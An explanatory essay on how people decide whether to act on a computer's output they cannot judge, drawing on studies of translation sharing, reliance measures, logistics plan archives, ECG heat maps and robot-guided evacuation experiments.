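# Accepting a computer's answer when you have no expectation to compare it with

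## The problem: judging a result with nothing to compare it to

People often have to act on a computer's answer that they cannot judge for themselves. For example, an English speaker might use a translation program to turn official COVID-19 guidance into Spanish for a neighbour who reads only Spanish. The English speaker cannot read the result but still has to decide whether to hand it over. The translation could help the neighbour, or it could give them the wrong instructions about an infectious disease.

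In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers in the United States to decide which Spanish translations were safe to send. On average, participants rated their own Spanish at 1.83 out of 5. Each saw twenty English sentences with their translations, of which ten were sound and ten needed checking by a bilingual reader. They judged the translations first on their own and then with one of four aids: coloured highlights on suspect Spanish words, a short assessment by a language model (a program that generates text), a translation of the Spanish back into English, or a table of questions with answers from both the English original and the back-translation. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole task.

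Three conditions together define the situation. First, the user decides as soon as the result arrives, with no time to study the matter. A one-off decision of this kind is an *ad hoc decision*. Second, the user has no intuition about what result would be normal or odd. Third, the user has no structured expectation. An *expectation* is an idea, held before the result arrives, of what a right result would look like, and it is *structured* if the user can write it down as features to look for. A *plausibility check* compares a result with the user's own expectation of it, so the user cannot do one under these conditions.

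The problem becomes easier if any of the conditions is removed. With a day to spare, the English speaker could find a bilingual friend. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2021) describes how logistics planners and heart specialists check a program's output for patterns they already have in mind. Real cases also meet the conditions only to some degree. Someone who knows no Spanish can still see whether a telephone number is unchanged in the translation. Ki and colleagues computed a score that weights each judgement by the participant's confidence. Someone who was always right and fully confident would score 1, and someone who guessed would score about 0. Before receiving any help, the group that later saw the highlights scored 0.156 and the group that later saw the question table scored 0.282, so the participants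 knew very little but did somewhat better than guessing.

*Trust* is the belief that a system's result is good enough to act on, and *reliance* is acting on it. A person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is the best option available. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how willing people said they were to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less. One explained that distrust had made checking necessary. The sender of a Spanish text may distrust it just as much but has no evidence to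 check.

### When a result is good enough to act on

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes trust as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it, and argues that this decision depends on a person's goals and aversion to risk as well as on what the person knows. Páez leaves open whether decision theory can capture trust in AI systems. It can at least fix how sure a person needs to be. Let p be the probability that the result is right. Acting on a right result brings a gain B, acting on a wrong one brings a loss L, and not acting brings zero. The expected value of acting is then pB − (1 − p)L, and this is positive when

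p > L / (B + L).

If a good translation gains 1 point and a bad one loses 4, a translation is worth using only when the probability that it is good is above 4/5, or 0.8. That threshold falls to 0.5 if a bad translation loses 1 point, and rises to 0.99 if it loses 99.

The value of not acting may not be zero. Keeping the translation in a drawer does little harm, but doing nothing in an emergency may be dangerous. If not acting causes a loss of c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(B + L), and once c exceeds L it makes sense to act on any result.

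Now suppose the user knows the program's average accuracy but nothing that distinguishes one result from another. Then p is the same for every result, so the user should accept all of them or none. With a threshold of 0.8, the user should accept everything from a program that is 85% accurate, including the 15% of results that are wrong. If the program is 75% accurate, the user should reject everything, losing three correct results for each wrong one avoided. Schemmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people who have an answer of their own. If a system's errors are random and undetectable, a person should always follow the system when it does better than the person on average, and never when it does worse.

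### What a check adds

That information has to come from a check, and Bayes' rule gives its worth. Suppose that the program is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of right results pass some check and that 40% of wrong results pass it too. Out of 1,000 results:

| | Pass the check | Fail the check | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Share that is right | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

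A pass raises p from 0.8 to about 0.90, and a fail lowers it to 0.25. The calculation is quicker in odds, which are 4 to 1 in favour of the result before the check. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, giving 9.5 to 1, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, giving 1 to 3. With B = 1 and L = 4, accepting all 1,000 results gives a net benefit of 800 − 800 = 0, the same as rejecting them all. Accepting only those that pass gives 760 − 320 = 440, so the program becomes useful even with a poor check that passes two in five wrong results.

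If right and wrong results pass a check equally often, the multiplier is 1 and p stays where it was, however high the pass rate is. A reader without Spanish might check that the text has Spanish-looking words, accents in plausible places and about the same length as the English. Nearly all translations pass that check, whether sound or faulty. A *discriminating check* is one that right results pass more often than wrong ones do, but the gap between the two pass rates has to be wide enough for the stakes. If the loss from a bad translation is 19, the threshold is 0.95. A pass that raises p only to 0.90 falls short of it, so the user should not use the translation whether it passes or fails.

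The question in each of the eight cases below is whether people can carry out a check of this kind when they have to decide. The extreme case is a *certificate*, extra output that lets anyone confirm a result without trusting the program. An *explanation*, meaning anything given with a result to show why it was produced or why it is right, may or may not provide such a check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect on following advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The overall score can rise even if people get no better at telling right results from wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time and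 an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to accept any result, they gain four points on the right results and lose one on the wrong results, for a net gain of three.

### Trust built on past use

Most people who use a navigation system never check its routes. They trust it because it has worked before. Andras, Esterle and colleagues (2018), in *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, call this *inductive trust*. It can also come from watching somebody else use the machine, using something very similar, or hearing from a trusted source how it behaves. Once people have this trust, they rely on the machine more or less automatically.

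A first-time user has no experience with the machine, and if it is new to everybody, there is no one to ask either. Andras and colleagues propose that an explanation beforehand can substitute for experience. Someone who knows how the machine will act sees less risk in using it, and so has a reason to try it. Early adopters then gain experience, and their friends rely on them.

Andras and colleagues did not test this argument. It also depends on early adopters, who they assume are comfortable with technology and know something about the field. An ordinary user facing an ad hoc decision has neither advantage. Lower *perceived* risk is good only if the real risk is low, and the makers of a bad machine can also explain clearly how it works. Unless users can judge whether an explanation is sound, it won't help them distinguish a good machine from a bad one.

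Andras and colleagues also want explanations to repair trust after a surprise. When a navigation system leaves the usual route, the driver loses confidence in it, then regains that confidence on learning of an accident ahead. But that driver knows the usual route. A driver in an unfamiliar city doesn't have one, so neither a detour nor a wrong turn comes as a surprise.

It may take more uses than people expect to establish that a system is reliable. Suppose that a system has the same error rate e at every use and that its errors are independent. The chance of n uses without an error is then (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an e of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the "rule of three". After n uses without an error, the error rate may still be about 3/n, in the sense that any higher rate would have produced at least one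 error with a probability above 95%. After 30 good results, for example, the error rate may still be about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 20%, as the threshold of 0.8 requires, takes about 15 uses without an error, and the threshold of 0.99 takes about 300. The approximation is too crude for very small n, but the exact formula shows that the error rate may still be 63% after three good results.

The rule gives a worst case, while the acceptance rule uses a best estimate, which is less strict. A user who starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely would pass the 0.8 mark after four clean uses, but nothing supports that assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Both calculations also assume that the user found out whether each earlier result was right. Someone who has sent a neighbour fifteen translations and heard no complaint may not have found out, because the neighbour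 may have been too polite to mention errors.

### What a novice can learn about an expert

People faced the same difficulty with human experts long before they faced it with machines. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes two options for the novice: judge the issue itself, or judge the reliability of those who testify. Training gives the experts such an advantage that judging the issue is hopeless, so Goldman looks for evidence about the experts. He lists five kinds: the arguments they give, agreement from further experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman wrote only about people, so whether each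 kind of evidence also applies to a machine has to be considered separately.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice cannot judge. The novice can still watch two experts debate, and if one answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because coaching produces them too. These signs are of little help in judging a computer's answer, because a single program has no opponent to answer and a language model can write smooth prose in support of a wrong answer. In the translation experiment, the written assessments led participants to change a right decision into a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, against 7.2% for back-translations and 7.8% for the question table, although participants found all three equally helpful. Statements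 that the novice can judge remain useful when they come from a computer. A back-translation, for example, turns a question about Spanish into a comparison of two English texts.

*Agreement.* Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that a second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's followers agree in both cases, so a thousand of them count for no more than the guru alone. The same is true of followers who agree only 40% of the time, if the rate is the same for the guru's truths and mistakes. This is the same condition that a discriminating check has to meet, and it applies equally to machines. Two apps that run on the same model will tend to agree on its errors, while a program built separately, from other data, may be a real second opinion. The back-translations in the experiment had some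 of this independence, because the researchers took reference translations with errors already planted in them and used a separate program, Google Translate, to turn them back into English. Someone who uses one program in both directions has less assurance, since a word it mistranslates on the way out may come back looking fine.

Academic degrees and professional licences are *appraisals*, since they record that established experts found a candidate competent. The equivalents for machines are published tests, audits and official approvals. A user who relies on these depends on the testers, which is often reasonable because testers have time and knowledge that the user lacks.

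*Interests.* Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The same kind of evidence applies to a program if we consider its maker, which has income to protect even though the program does not. A shopping assistant whose maker earns a commission calls for the same caution as a salesperson. Evidence of such interests is fairly easy to find.

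Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices who cannot judge answers in a field would seem unable to judge past answers too, but Goldman replies that many statements are esoteric only for a time. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who repeatedly sees an expert proved right in this way has good reason to trust the expert's next forecast. Track records also work well for machines, sometimes better than for people, because testers can run a program on thousands of questions whose answers they know. However, users never find out whether some results were right, as with the translation that the neighbour politely accepts. An update may also replace the program overnight, leaving a record that describes only the earlier version.

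Appraisals, interests and track records are evidence about the program as a whole. They shift p for every result together, so a user with no other evidence can only accept every result or none. Arguments that a layperson can follow and agreement from an independent source are evidence about the single result, so they are where a user could look for a check that separates correct results from incorrect ones.

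### Measuring whether people accept the right results

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people should aim to follow AI advice if and only if it is right, but that they often cannot do this. Following advice in this way is *appropriate reliance*, and accepting wrong results is *overreliance*. To measure how close people come to appropriate reliance, a researcher needs the *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the system. Establishing the ground truth can take some effort. For the translation experiment, five bilingual annotators rated forty sentences. They agreed only moderately overall, and the researchers kept the twenty sentences on which agreement was high.

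Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures now in common use. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the participant switched to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant kept the first answer. The measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the advice or on personal judgement.

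Both measures therefore require a first answer. Without one, no case counts toward either, and each becomes zero divided by zero. Most research on the subject starts with people who have an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked participants to decide before they saw the advice. Researchers can make people guess when they have no idea, but the measures then record what people do with a guess.

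The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues comes close to this. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and without help they were right about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The advice was designed to be right in half the cases. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in 29.59% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28.13%. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice was, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% of cases in which participants resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could tell it was wrong. When the influential words were highlighted as an explanation, participants switched to right advice in 38.87% of cases and to wrong advice in 30.55%, so the gap grew from about 1.5 points to about 8. Only the rise for right advice was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.05).

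This subtraction also works without a first answer, using the acceptance rate when the result is right minus the acceptance rate when it is wrong. A person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a person who discriminates perfectly scores 1. A person who follows the check from the worked example exactly scores 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. About half the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis already compare final decisions with the ground truth in roughly this way. Schemmer and colleagues object that a person may follow right advice only because it matches what they already thought. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply when the person had no prior answer.

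Both rates still need to be reported, because different pairs of rates can have the same difference. A lenient user who accepts 95% of right results and 40% of wrong ones has a difference of 55 percentage points, and so does a strict user who accepts 60% and 5%. If the program is right 80% of the time, with B = 1 and L = 4, the two users also get the same average return. At L = 20, the lenient user loses 0.84 per result on average and the strict user gains 0.28.

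In the translation experiment, half the translations were sound, so the difference can be calculated from the share of correct decisions. It was 0.53 with the question table, 0.43 with back-translation, 0.39 with the written assessment and 0.29 with the highlights, which marked words in a language the participants could not read. In every group except the one with written assessments, participants judged sound translations significantly more accurately than faulty ones. In most of their mistakes, they would have sent the neighbour a bad translation.

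## Route plans and heart traces: how experts check results against patterns

Logistics planners and heart specialists are better placed to do a plausibility check than the English speaker with the Spanish text, because they already know what a good delivery plan or a healthy heart trace looks like. Guckert and colleagues developed their framework from these two cases. They suggest that experts will trust a program more if it helps them find familiar patterns in its results. They ran no user study, so this remains a hypothesis, and it concerns people who already have expectations.

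### An archive of delivery plans

Delivery vans add to congestion and pollution in city centres. One remedy is the micro-depot, such as a locker or container near the centre. A large vehicle stocks it, and couriers on foot, on cargo bikes or in electric vans carry the parcels the last stretch. A planner must choose which depots to use and which courier serves each customer, and there are far too many combinations to compare by hand.

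Guckert and colleagues search these combinations with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that dates from 2015. Many optimisation programs return a single best plan, but MAP-Elites returns a large archive of good plans that differ from one another. It works as follows:

1. Begin with a tour on which one supply vehicle visits every customer, and add instructions that hand some customers to couriers. The instruction "5, 3, MD1, WALK" takes the fifth, sixth and seventh customers off the tour and gives them to a walking courier based at depot 1.
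2. Measure four characteristics of the resulting plan: emissions, distance, number of couriers and delivery time. Convert each to a 20-point scale. The four scores together form the address of a "bin", such as 5:4:2:12. There are 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 bins.
3. If the bin is empty, put the plan in it. If another plan is already there, keep the cheaper one and discard the other.
4. Make a new plan by copying one from the archive or combining two, change it at random, and go back to step 2.

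After many rounds, each filled bin holds the cheapest plan found so far with that mix of characteristics.

### What the history of a bin explains

A planner who is surprised by a plan will want to know how the program arrived at it. Simple methods make this easy. If a program always drives to the nearest unvisited customer, B follows A because B was nearest, but the resulting routes are poor. MAP-Elites finds better plans through random changes, which have no such reasons behind them. Guckert and colleagues therefore offer the planner a log of everything that has occupied a bin. They print the log of bin 20:20:9:18, which includes these entries:

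| Update | Cost | Emissions | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977.11 | 45.48 | 21.25 | 11.66 |
| 1 | 930.21 | 48.15 | 21.04 | 12.11 |
| 4 | 919.24 | 40.92 | 21.10 | 10.61 |
| 5 | 881.60 | 48.70 | 21.15 | 11.41 |
| 11 | 875.32 | 45.53 | 20.88 | 10.67 |
| 12 | 874.23 | 44.88 | 20.87 | 11.00 |

The cost falls by about 10.5% over the twelve updates, and every plan uses five couriers. At the last update, emissions drop a little while the delivery time rises. Guckert and colleagues suspect that a slower but cleaner courier took over one of the delivery runs. They have to guess because the log does not record which deliveries changed. It does record which bins each new plan came from, but only a specialist in the algorithm can interpret those entries.

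Update 5 is more useful to a planner. The cost fell by 37.64, but emissions rose from 40.92 to 48.70. The algorithm keeps only the cheapest plan in each bin, so it discarded one with lower emissions. A planner who cares most about emissions has a reason to look in other bins.

The history doesn't show why a particular customer gets a walking courier, and the falling cost isn't evidence that the final plan is good. Step 3 admits a plan to an occupied bin only if it is cheaper, so the cost falls in every bin even if the program's cost figures are wrong. The shrinking improvements are slightly more informative. Update 5 came within the first 5% of the recorded time, and the seven updates after it saved only another 7.37. However, a search can also slow down because it is stuck, and proving how close a plan is to the cheapest possible one requires a different method.

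### Turning expectations into a score

Planners can judge a plan by its features as well as by its history. They might expect two neighbouring customers to be next to each other on the route, or a customer in a pedestrian precinct to get a courier on foot or on a bicycle. Guckert and colleagues write each plan as a string of text and each expectation as a *regular expression*, which is a search pattern for text. In the first of their three examples, C2B means that customer 2 gets a bicycle courier. The second, C1\DC2\D, matches plans in which customer 2 comes straight after customer 1, whatever the vehicle, because \D matches any character except a digit. The final \D prevents a match with customer 20. The third example matches plans that use depot 2.

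The *confidence factor* of a plan is the percentage of the user's expectations that it meets. Suppose the user has three expectations, and a plan contains C1VC2V, meaning that a van serves customer 1 and then customer 2, and doesn't use depot 2. The plan meets only the expectation about the order of the customers, so its confidence factor is 33%. If a bicycle courier serves both customers instead, the string becomes C1BC2B, the plan meets a second expectation, and the factor rises to 67%.

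The program can calculate this percentage for every plan in the archive and highlight those that score well. The formula gives all expectations equal weight, even though a van that cannot enter a precinct makes a plan unusable, while a small detour only makes it more expensive. A planner should therefore check which expectations failed as well as the percentage.

Good plans will score higher than bad ones only if the expectations are sound. Guckert and colleagues imagine an experienced planner who believes a van should always deliver when it passes a customer. The algorithm finds a better plan in which vans sometimes pass customers without delivering. The planner will very likely reject it, and the confidence factor would support that mistake.

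For this reason they warn against making the confidence factor part of what the algorithm optimises. The search might settle on plans that reflect the user's prejudices instead of the best plans. Treating expectations as fixed constraints could also exclude good plans that nobody had thought of. They prefer to leave the search alone and apply the patterns afterwards, so that users can also find plans that break an expectation. A planner who wanted a bicycle courier for customer 2 might discover that a walking courier keeps emissions just as low.

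Guckert and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when the program gives a poor rating to a plan that has the features the planner expects. The planner may find another plan in the archive that meets the requirements, which the researchers consider the best outcome and a particular strength of MAP-Elites. The planner may learn from the result and revise the expectations. Developers may change the cost formula to fit the planner's views better, which takes time and money. Or the planner may reject the result, and trust breaks down. Someone who has to decide at once can pick another plan or refuse, but hardly has time to study whether a long-held belief is wrong. None of the outcomes establishes whether the planner or the program's rating was right, since the planner can accept or reject a plan wrongly.

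### Marks and heat maps on a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike called the R peak. The gaps between R peaks are nearly equal in a healthy person with a steady rhythm, but they vary widely in atrial fibrillation, a disorder that increases the risk of stroke.

Guckert and colleagues wrote a database query that finds the R peaks. It looks for a dip in the signal, a rise to more than 300 units above the low point, and the start of another fall, all within 50 milliseconds. The program then measures the gaps between peaks and marks in red any that differ from the average by more than one standard deviation. Doctors still see the full trace in its familiar form.

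Cardiologists need to see the heart trace itself, because a red mark isn't a diagnosis. If the standard deviation comes from the same recording, even a very regular heartbeat will have some marks. When the gaps between beats follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from the average and are marked. A cardiologist can see that the marked gaps barely differ from the others, but a layperson might notice only the red.

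Some heart problems have no pattern simple enough for a query. Scar tissue in the heart muscle causes scattered changes that only well-trained specialists can see, if anyone can. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, can detect it. Guckert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show which parts of the trace had influenced the network. LRP works back from the network's output through its layers, dividing the score among the points of the input. In the resulting heat map, red and yellow parts support the diagnosis and blue parts count against it.

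Guckert and colleagues give the example of a patient whom the network correctly diagnosed. The heat map emphasised the R peaks and the T waves, which are smaller bumps later in each beat. They found this reasonable because the heights of both can indicate structural changes in the heart. But the map also showed a blue patch at the start of one recording channel. The patient's breathing had changed the distance between the heart and the electrode, and the network had treated the resulting change in the signal as evidence against the disease.

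A doctor who rejected every result with a flawed heat map would have rejected this correct diagnosis. The flaw matters more as a warning that a breathing artefact might cause a wrong result in other patients. Recognising the patch as an artefact also took medical knowledge.

### When the heat map itself is wrong

Later work also casts doubt on the parts of such heat maps that look reassuring. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, tested 13 heat-map methods on networks that detect four heart conditions. Clinical guidelines specify which part of the trace matters for each condition. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, that part is the ST segment, a low stretch between the R peak and the T wave.

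LRP-ε, a version of LRP, placed only 4.6% of its emphasis on the ST segment, compared with 38.1% for random emphasis. A version adjusted to be less sensitive to the height of the signal placed 63.8% there. Both maps describe the same network, so they can't both accurately show what it relied on. The emphasis from LRP-ε mostly followed the height of the signal, with an average correlation of 0.67. LRP-ε did well on two conditions for which the tall part of the trace is also the important part. R peaks and T waves are tall, so the emphasis on them in the 2021 heat map may have come partly from the method rather than from what the network had learned.

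Gumpfer and colleagues measured whether the maps agree with medical guidelines, which they distinguish from whether the maps describe the network accurately. If a network uses the wrong part of the trace, an accurate map should look wrong to a doctor. Choosing the method whose maps best match the guidelines could therefore hide the fault, just as building the planner's prejudices into the search could hide a better route.

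Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, examined 12 methods of making heat maps, including several of the same ones, using 873,710 heart traces. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. Average accuracy was high for all nine diagnoses, but the heat maps varied from network to network. The average correlation between maps made by the same method ranged from 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the method. With three of the methods, the maps still partly resembled the originals after the researchers replaced everything the network had learned with random values. A doctor could find such a map convincing even though part of it doesn't depend on the network's training.

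### Tests with doctors

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, tested whether marks on a heart trace help doctors reach the right diagnosis. They gave 23 hospital physicians nine traces each: three plain, three with the relevant segments marked, and three with a written diagnosis. They told the physicians that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced the marks and diagnoses, although all of them were in fact correct.

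The physicians scored 56% on average with plain traces, 66% with marks and 80% with a written diagnosis, though the difference between plain and marked traces was not statistically significant. Marks raised the share of viewing time that physicians spent on the relevant segments from 31% to 50%, but those who looked longer did not diagnose better. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. The written diagnosis was always correct, and Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians still did not believe it because they could not find the supporting signs in the trace. If so, their plausibility checks made them reject right answers. The experiment did not test whether the checks would also have caught wrong answers, because no aid was ever wrong.

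Surveys are more favourable to explanations, but they record opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that explanatory reports increased their trust in a program's heart-trace results. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), 23 clinicians valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate. Their trust would then be closer to inductive trust, which depends on past performance.

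Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, argue that the effect of heat maps on doctors' decisions is still largely unexplored. They call for randomised studies to compare how often doctors override a program's errors when they see only its prediction with how often other doctors do so when they also see an explanation. Bauer (2025), in *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, registered a trial with this comparison, planned for about 130 physicians and medical students, but the registry entry contains no results.

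The trial uses heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM, which is a questionable choice. Arends and colleagues altered the 30% of each trace that Grad-CAM rated most important, and the networks still separated patients with and without a condition well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they altered the parts picked out by another method, SmoothGrad, the score fell to about 0.50. If the heat maps don't help doctors in the trial, the reason could be Grad-CAM rather than heat maps in general.

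### The same tools without expectations

If a planner has three expectations and a delivery plan meets two of them, the confidence factor is 67%. Someone with no experience of logistics who has to approve the plan immediately has stated no expectations, so the factor is 0/0, which is undefined. A program could make the plan look bad by displaying 0%, or excellent by displaying 100% because no expectation had failed. The newcomer could make up some expectations, but the score would then measure agreement with guesses.

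The range of alternatives is still of some use to people who don't know what a good plan looks like, since they may still know that they want low emissions. ElVis, a tool presented by Guckert and colleagues, draws each plan as a line across several vertical axes, one for each characteristic. Users select the range they want on an axis, and the tool highlights the plans that fit. A newcomer can then see whether the archive contains a plan that is both cheaper and cleaner. But the program calculated all the costs and emissions with the same formulas, so an error in the formulas affects every alternative. The choice can also be overwhelming, and Guckert and colleagues ask whether choosing from 160,000 plans is any improvement.

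*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the user's influence over the choice as a reason for greater trust. A planner brings knowledge to that decision, but a newcomer may feel the same increase in trust without any more evidence that the plan is right.

The history of a bin helps the newcomer even less, because it shows the cost falling, as it would in any bin. A more promising approach is to give the newcomer expectations. In *Automated, Explainable Rule Extraction from MAP-Elites archives*, Urquhart, Höhl and Hart (2021) looked for short rules that summarise what the plans in an archive have in common. One such rule might be that cheap plans use many walking couriers and few electric vans. A newcomer could read the rules first and then check whether a proposed plan follows them.

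Urquhart and colleagues used 3,860 plans from five delivery problems based on Frankfurt. They looked for rules that predict low emissions, short delivery times, low running costs or low fixed costs, where "low" means the lowest of five levels. One method, CN2, builds if–then rules directly. The other, genetic programming, evolves more complicated rules through random changes and selection. They measured each rule's *precision*, the share of plans matching the rule that have the predicted property. Among the three most precise rules for each goal, precision ranged from 50% to 79% with CN2 and from 71% to 100% with genetic programming. Because the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the plans were "low", a precision of 50% is no better than chance.

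Balancing the data also makes the rules look more accurate than they would be in use. The full archive contained 535 fast plans and 3,325 slow ones, but the researchers randomly removed most of the slow ones. One rule for short delivery times recommends few walking and cycle couriers, more electric vans and a moderate number of depots. In the balanced data, it matched 65 fast plans and 23 slow ones, a precision of 74%. In the full archive, it would match about 143 slow plans, and its precision would be about 31%. That is still better than the 14% chance of picking a fast plan at random, but a newcomer who relied on the 74% figure would be far too confident.

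Urquhart and colleagues also asked a logistics expert what they would expect to reduce emissions, time and costs. The expert named twelve things, and nine of them appeared in at least one rule. The other three exposed differences between the expert's picture of the problem and the program's:

- The expert expected low emissions to require *fewer* electric vehicles, because making batteries causes pollution. Most of the rules for low emissions called for more electric vans, because the program counted only emissions from travel.
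- The expert expected parcel shops, where people collect their own parcels, to save time. The program had no information about parcel shops.
- The expert expected low fixed costs to go with few cycle couriers, but some of the rules called for many.

Urquhart and colleagues suggest that developers could use such mismatches to improve the program, and this may be the best use of the rules. The rules are much less useful to a newcomer as a check, because they come from the same archive as the plans and repeat its omissions. A plan full of electric vans would pass the emissions rules, and a newcomer who tested it would have no reason to think about batteries. Rules drawn from an independent source, such as plans that experienced planners had used successfully, would be a better test.

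An experiment with laypeople shows how explanations can help without providing a check of this kind. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. They started from a program's recommended settings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without explanations, and with 54% when an explanation told them which settings to change and roughly what values to try. Presenting the explanation as a chart, a rule or a sentence made no measurable difference. Average trust scores rose slightly, from 58.6 to 61.2.

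Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations before cooking three with them, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The explanations also helped by narrowing the answer, and participants never had to decide whether to accept or reject a recommendation. They had up to five attempts at each egg and learned after each attempt whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked. The newcomer with the delivery plan, however, has to approve it before the first van leaves.

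## Following a robot out of a burning building

A person in a burning building has seconds to decide whether to follow a robot, while the newcomer with the delivery plan has until the first van leaves. The robot's answer is a direction to walk in, and a visitor who doesn't know the building can't tell whether it leads out and may not get a second try. Researchers study this decision by giving people a guide robot in a mock or virtual emergency, often after letting them watch it make mistakes.

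### The mock fire at Georgia Tech

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes an experiment with a real robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the experiment was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some participants, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

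The researchers then filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it guide badly. Computerworld New Zealand reports that five people who had seen it break down followed it too. In another test with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room that furniture partly blocked. According to Gizmodo Australia, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. R&D World gives totals for all 42 participants, from which the results for the last five follow by subtraction:

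| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor guidance earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot "broken down" earlier | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remaining participants | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. All thirteen followed it, but the group was so small that as many as 21% of such people might still refuse, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

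It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through, and the robot pointed to another exit. A careful person who didn't know the building might have concluded that the fire was near the front door and gone the same way. The dark room was a better test because it had no visible exit. Four of the six people there didn't leave by the safe route, but all six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

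### Online mazes, with and without an emergency

The same group got different results in a computer simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find the only exit from a virtual office building. Participants played two rounds in different mazes, choosing before each whether to use a guide robot. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for 90 seconds before finding it or led the participant to a corner with no exit and stopped.

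In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Of the 60 people who had followed a bad robot in the first round, 42 chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 who had followed a good robot. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed much more in whether they said they trusted the robot: 24 of the 60 did for the bad robot, and 24 of the 30 for the good one. A third of those who had followed a bad robot used it again without saying that they trusted it.

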